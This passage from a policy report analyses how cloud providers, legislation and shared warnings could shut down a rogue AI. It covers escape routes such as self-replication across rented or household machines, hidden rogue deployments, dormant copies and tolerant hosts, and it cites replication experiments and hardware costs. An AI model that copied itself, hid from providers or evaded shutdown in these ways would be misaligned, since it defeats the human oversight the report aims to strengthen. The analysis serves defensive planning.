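This bar is much higher than the one in AWS's contract. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed would almost certainly not have met it, nor would the hypothetical AI that quietly translates documents, since it hasn't compromised anything. The power is for an emergency already under way, and by then a provider may have had grounds to suspend the same workload for days.

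The wording may also not cover an escaped AI. The amendment counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if someone has made it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to companies that run essential services. A popular chatbot would qualify, but an AI running secretly on eight rented GPUs might not, because it has no users.

Two members of the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron, proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version partly closes this gap, because the emergency could involve any AI system operating from a data centre. But the minister could still order the shutdown of only a widely deployed AI system or a whole data centre, so stopping a hidden AI on eight GPUs might require shutting down the entire data centre.

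Both versions would require data-centre operators to install the technology needed to obey an order, set up secure channels to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. The Lords version would extend these duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale, and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for failing to meet them. A cloud company that rents space in someone else's data centre might fall into neither group. The data-centre operator would get the order instead, but it can't single out the program of one cloud customer.

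The amendment also has safeguards. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have to complete a review before reopening. If officials used separate enforcement powers against an operator they believed was breaking the rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. The text doesn't expressly give the same right to a company that receives a shutdown order, though the company could presumably challenge the decision under general law.

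Kidron separately proposed "red lines" for AI services. Before offering a product in the UK, its developer would have to show that the product could not evade shutdown, and that it could not copy itself or acquire computing power on its own to a dangerous extent. This requirement would apply before an escape, but proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one.

### Support, objections and the bill's progress

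Clement-Jones called the shutdown power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, also welcomed it, even though a company like his might have to obey such orders. But he argued that Britain's dependence on foreign cloud companies already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. He wants public bodies to buy from British suppliers first, which would help Civo.

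The government rejected the proposal in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks one country's switch can't work without the cooperation of providers and the rest of the infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report.

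The government's objection is stronger against a model hosted abroad that people in Britain use over the internet than against an AI attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Slough. Shutting down the machines in Slough would stop that copy, even if others were running abroad. The objection also fits poorly with the government's other plans. A week before the BBC report, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

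The amendment has made little progress. The Commons completed its first consideration of the bill on 16 June without adding it, and a Lords committee began detailed work on 1 September, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On Boost's half of the problem, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records.

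Peers defeated the government twice in October, but those votes were about regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections might reveal a dangerous model earlier, but they wouldn't stop a copy that was already running.

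The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government opposes the shutdown power, so the power seems unlikely to become law through this bill.

### Similar powers in other countries

Since December 2021, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has let a minister authorise orders to companies, including those that store or process data, during a serious cyber incident. If a company is unwilling or unable to respond, the government can, as a last resort, have its signals intelligence agency intervene in the company's systems. The act wasn't written with rogue AI in mind, but an intervention could target a single machine, which makes it a better fit for a hidden AI than a power to close data centres.

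In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines of customers who rented enough computing to train the largest models. The governor vetoed it. Like Egan and Heim's threshold, the requirement would probably not have covered an escaped AI that only needed to run a finished model. ITPro reports that US lawmakers have since proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

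### What a government order adds to a contract

A provider's contract allows it to suspend a workload, but a government order can require it to. An order matters most when the provider would otherwise hesitate, for instance because the AI pays its bills or is running in a major customer's account. It also matters for hosts that ignore complaints, as long as they operate where the government can enforce it.

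An order would make more difference to Google than to AWS, because AWS can already terminate a customer at a government's request and Google needs more than a request. An order could help both companies where a negotiated contract restricts suspension. An EU bank that lost a critical service would also find it harder to blame a provider that was obeying the law.

Governments can act on evidence they can't share. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts messages showing that an AI is preparing to attack the power grid from a particular rented machine. Disclosing the messages might reveal how the agency got them. If the agency withheld them, the provider would have only an official's word, and its lawyers might want more if its contract requires a reasonable determination. A binding order would let the provider act without judging the evidence itself. The British proposal would limit this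 secrecy somewhat, since the minister would have to give Parliament reasons within a week.

An order could also coordinate several providers. If a rogue AI had copies at five companies, suspending one copy could warn the other four. A government could tell all five companies to isolate their machines at the same minute. The companies could try to arrange this among themselves, but antitrust law might make that difficult.

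A provider doesn't have to wait while all this is prepared. If a machine is attacking a hospital, the provider can isolate it under the contract within minutes, and officials can spend the next few hours deciding whether to order other companies to act. If the AI has several copies and hasn't started to attack, it may be better to wait for an order that reaches all of them together. That choice depends on knowing how many copies there are, and the first provider to notice one probably won't know.

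## Could a rogue AI run where suspension does not reach it?

A provider can suspend only the machines it controls, so a rogue AI could avoid suspension by running on hardware in a private office, at a host that ignores complaints, or in a country whose government won't help. Five large companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but an AI would need only a tiny part of the rest to keep running. It is much less clear that an AI confined to those places could become large enough to be dangerous.

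### Who could cut it off, place by place

| Where the AI runs | Who could cut it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer's own machines | The developer, and the cloud provider if the developer rents | Noticing it among the developer's ordinary jobs |
| One paid account | The provider | Finding grounds to act if the AI behaves well |
| Accounts at several providers | Each provider, for its own accounts only | Acting everywhere before the AI can react |
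| Compromised accounts | The provider or the account's owner | The honest owner may lose service too |
| A host that ignores complaints | The companies that supply its network connection, or the police | Cutting off the host's other customers |
| Privately owned hardware | The owner or the police | Finding the machine |
| A foreign data centre | Its operator or the local government | Getting either to cooperate |

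A rogue AI could stay with its developer and run as an extra, unapproved job on the developer's chips, which AI safety researchers call a rogue deployment. The podcaster Robert Wiblin traces the motive to training, in which developers reward models for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they can find. The developer could stop such a job as soon as it noticed. But training a frontier model already leaves many copies of its weights on many different chips, as *The Closing Window* points out, so the developer might not notice one more. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider would see only a major customer using machines it had paid for.

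Stopping an AI with accounts at five providers would take five suspensions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents that work across company boundaries, argues that nobody could enforce a shutdown of a whole population of self-copying agents once it was at large. Each company has authority only over its own systems. A government could order several providers to act together, but only where its laws apply.

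Hosting companies that sell tolerance of abuse still need an internet connection. The network companies that supply it could disconnect the whole host, though they would probably want strong evidence before taking hundreds of other customers offline.

If a rogue AI runs on privately owned hardware, there is no cloud contract to enforce. The owner's internet service provider could disconnect the building under its own terms of service, but it would usually see only encrypted traffic from an ordinary subscriber. Disconnection would also leave the AI running. Police could seize the machine, but they would normally need a warrant, so seizure would lack the speed that makes cloud providers useful.

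An agent that relies on a hosted model is far easier to copy than a large model, because it may consist of little more than a control program and a few text files. But even if the agent runs on private hardware, the company serving the model can cut off its access, unless the agent can switch to a model whose weights anyone can download.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can switch off their own machines in foreign data centres as well as at home. A rogue AI would be harder to suspend if it ran on the machines of a local operator that has no reason to listen to foreign complaints, in a country whose government has no reason to either. *The Closing Window* considers how governments could keep track of AI chips in such countries. It suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few uncooperative states, but that a large stock of untracked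 chips could make the task unworkable. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let anyone inspect the chips at their military sites.

### How much AI computing the large clouds own

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch converts different chips to a common unit based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

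These figures are estimates. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among particular companies. The dataset is meant to cover leading AI chips, so it presumably leaves out most of the gaming cards in people's homes, which can run smaller models.

Not every chip the five companies own is used by a customer they could suspend. Meta uses its chips mostly for its own work, and Google splits its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI notes that the five companies also use some chips they don't own. Overall, they could directly switch off roughly 70% of the world's AI computing, but a smaller share is available for outsiders to rent.

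The other 29% belongs to everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists smaller cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers among the owners it tracks. These figures can't be divided neatly into small rental companies, private owners and other countries, because the groups overlap. A small GPU rental company may be foreign, and a Chinese company may own chips that it never rents out.

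The share of computing outside the five companies fell from 37% to 29% in less than two years, but the world total almost certainly rose by more than the roughly 28% needed for the amount outside them to grow. *The Closing Window* reports that most AI chips are in US data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

The remaining 29% would also matter more to a rogue AI than the percentage suggests. If the world had ten million H100s, a round number chosen for the example, one ten-thousandth of them would be 1,000 chips, enough to run about 60 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. Even if the large clouds caught every rogue workload on their own hardware, those copies could still run elsewhere.

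Heavy AI use alone would not make a customer look suspicious either. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, so providers have many other customers running models.

### What a capable model runs on

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running a finished one takes far fewer. The first rows of the table show the hardware researchers used in two sets of tests in 2026. The last two rows are rough calculations that assume one byte of memory for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

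| Model | Hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 Android TV boxes, running slowly | $825 to buy |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | One A100 chip | $1–2 an hour to rent |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Two H100 chips | $5–8 an hour to rent |
| The largest open-weight models, about 1 terabyte | At least 13 H100s, so in practice two servers with 8 chips each | $40–64 an hour to rent |
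| A closed model with 5 trillion parameters | At least 63 H100s, or about eight servers | $160–256 an hour to rent |

Newer chips have more memory, so the largest models would need fewer of them. The calculations also leave out the extra memory a model needs while running. Still, they help explain why people disagree about whether a frontier model needs a data centre. A small company could house two servers in an office with enough power and cooling, but eight would be harder to hide and keep running.

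The developer of a closed model can shut down the copies it serves, and can complain of theft if somebody else is running one. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can do neither for the copies that other people download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that open-weight models had lagged frontier closed models by about four months since January, a gap comparable to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a closed model became able to survive on its own in January, a downloadable model might therefore be able to do so by early summer.

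The smallest of these models could eventually run on devices that no cloud company controls. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe tests Anthropic ran on cheap internet-connected devices. They conclude that a model able to copy itself between such devices would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point from which to switch it off.

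None of the open-weight models that Anthropic tested was both small enough to run on household gadgets and capable enough to spread by itself. In one experiment, Anthropic ran Gemma 4 on the TV boxes. In another, it tested whether models could spread across eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. The small models managed many of the individual steps but couldn't carry out the whole sequence.

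Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports three objections to Anthropic's study from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system: Anthropic's own software launched the AI programs, Anthropic had told them to spread, and the target machines needed no password. Those are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to well-protected devices. But many household gadgets are badly protected, which is why Anthropic chose to study them.

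Even a successful population would grow slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about 1,000 after a month and about a million after two. That leaves time to respond, but device makers, internet companies and millions of owners would have to act, and cloud providers could do little except protect their own machines.

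### Would hidden copies ever amount to much?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the case for concern in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In its scenario, AI agents acquire computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown without anyone controlling them. METR argued that authorities would struggle to shut down agents running on hidden clusters of machines. The authors disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach a dangerous scale.

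The argument about hidden clusters depends on each one being small. AI chips are spread around the world, and there is no complete register of who has them. A server or two uses too little electricity to attract much attention. If the agents worked in many separate groups, finding one group wouldn't necessarily expose the others. Even well-funded governments have struggled to eliminate hacker networks completely.

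This argument doesn't require rogue AIs to get a large share of the world's chips. Some people who accept it expect the rest of the world to shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and think the AIs' position would get worse as governments and companies became more careful about who received new chips. These people claim only that shutting down every copy could be very difficult.

Sceptics reply that such systems would operate at the margins of society under constant pursuit. A rogue AI would have to earn money, replace the machines it lost and avoid investigators, while legitimate developers with vastly more computing power built better models. The more work its copies did, the easier they would be to find. The sceptics add that it may be hard to stop an AI from committing crimes online, but it should be easier to stop it from spending the proceeds on computing.

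That last point currently looks weaker than the others because identity checks are patchy. In one online exchange about this argument, a participant said they had rented 24 H100s the previous week without an identity check. That many would be enough to run the largest open-weight models.

Much of the disagreement is about what everyone else would do in the meantime. If companies keep improving their models, a rogue AI with a few hundred chips will probably fall further behind. If governments halt AI development because it has become too dangerous, a rogue AI that could improve itself would no longer face that competition. Sceptics answer that countries able to agree on a halt could also agree to cut off rogue AIs' computing. But a halt might be easier to enforce against companies, which have offices and employees that inspectors can visit, than against hidden copies of a rogue AI.

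Evidence since 2024 has strengthened the case that AI systems can copy themselves. In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested the necessary skills separately rather than in one attempt. In a May 2026 test reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an open-weight model copied itself across a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines easy to break into and told the model where to find them. The paper suggests that finding vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would be the main bottleneck in the real world.

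Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the director of Palisade Research, which ran that test, as saying that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The test alone doesn't support that, because nobody was trying to stop the model. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, which leaves little time for a provider that handles complaints by hand, but an alert provider could notice the large file transfers and sudden GPU use.

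There is less evidence that an AI would try to escape and spread without being told to. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but that full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

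No experiment has shown how long an AI would last under pursuit, so the closest evidence comes from human criminals. Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of Trickbot's 128 known servers within six days, even though the gang was adding new ones. This suggests determined pursuit can quickly shrink a scattered operation but may leave a remnant. It therefore seems plausible that a few rogue AIs could survive for months, but a population that rivals a leading developer seems unlikely as long as large companies keep buying most of the chips.

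A remnant could still matter if it contained a dormant copy of the AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating the threat, partly because an adversarial system might leave such copies on many devices. If authorities lifted containment too early, the AI could restart from one of those copies. A suspended account poses the same risk because providers usually keep its stored files for weeks. They would need to find and lock any copy of the weights before restoring the customer's access.

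### How faster suspension changes the numbers

Faster suspension can help even if providers never find every copy of a rogue AI. Suppose the AI opens 20 new cloud accounts each day, and providers suspend each one after two days. About 40 accounts are then live at any time, because the average number of live accounts equals the number opened per day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts (Little's law). If providers cut the average life of an account to one day, the number of live accounts falls to about 20.

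The most important assumption is that the AI keeps opening accounts at the same rate whatever the providers do. If it responded to faster suspensions by opening 40 accounts a day, it would be back to 40 live accounts. The other assumptions are that the process has run long enough for the number of live accounts to level off, that a suspension stops everything in the account, and that all the accounts are equally useful to the AI.

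The source of the new accounts also matters. If one hidden copy of the AI on private hardware opens all 20, providers can reduce the number of live accounts but never to zero, because the hidden copy will open 20 more the next day.

But suppose the live accounts open the new ones. If 40 accounts open 20 a day, each opens an average of one during its two-day life, and the number of live accounts stays the same. If providers halve that life to one day, each account opens only half as many. Successive generations then shrink from 40 accounts to 20, 10 and 5, and eventually none are left, whereas the number would only have halved if the new accounts were opened at a fixed rate.

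A single slow host can undo much of this work. Suppose that, of 20 accounts opened each day, 18 are with providers that suspend them after two days and two are with a host that takes 60 days. The fast providers will have 36 live accounts and the slow host will have 120. If the fast providers took one day instead of two, the total would fall from 156 to 138, or only 12%. If the slow host took 30 days instead of 60, the total would fall by 60. Once the large clouds respond reasonably quickly, getting the worst hosts to act sooner might therefore help more than cutting a few more hours from the large clouds' response times.

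### What shared warnings could add

A provider that suspends a rogue AI may know which addresses the AI contacted, which payment details it gave and what some of its files look like. If other providers received this information, they could recognise and suspend the AI's next account sooner, or refuse to open it.

In the original example, suppose that warnings help providers recognise half of the new accounts and suspend them after 12 hours. The AI changes enough details to hide the other half, which still last two days. The number of live accounts would fall from 40 to 25, of which five match a warning and 20 don't. Warnings could therefore help a lot even if the AI adapted to many of them.

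Providers could also use warnings to isolate an AI's copies at several companies at once, without waiting for a government order.

Technology companies already have several ways to exchange warnings. IT-ISAC, a US membership organisation, circulates technical signs of attacks, such as malicious addresses, among its members. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Google also shares data with Anthropic about customers who use Claude Fable 5 on its cloud. These arrangements connect some of the relevant companies, but none is publicly known to let one cloud provider get its competitors to stop a suspected rogue AI within the hour.

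Providers have reason to be cautious about warning each other because of US limits on disclosing customers' files, the possible lapse of the protections for sharing signs of an attack, and the risk of an antitrust claim. A warning that lets each provider decide for itself should be easier to defend than an agreement to refuse the same customers.

Companies also have commercial reasons to stay quiet. A provider that warns its competitors may have to admit that it hosted a rogue AI, perhaps for weeks. If the AI was running in a major customer's account, that customer would probably want to keep the break-in private.

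Providers would also have to decide which warnings to believe, because a competitor, a criminal or the AI itself could send a false one to get an honest company cut off. They could reduce this risk by accepting warnings only from known contacts and asking for evidence, such as logs with exact times. Warnings would also need expiry dates, because a cloud address used by an AI may be reassigned to another customer within days.

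Even an honest warning could be wrong, and sharing it would spread the mistake. When Google suspended Railway in May 2026, Railway still had machines at AWS and hardware of its own. If AWS had automatically acted on a warning from Google, Railway would have lost its AWS machines too, along with the chance to rebuild there. A provider that receives a warning should therefore check its own evidence, and perhaps isolate one machine while it does so.

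Small GPU rental companies may be the hardest to reach with warnings. A company with ten employees may have nobody awake to read an urgent message at 3 a.m., and may not belong to any of the groups that circulate warnings. If only the largest providers share warnings, an AI they turn away could still rent from a company that never received one.
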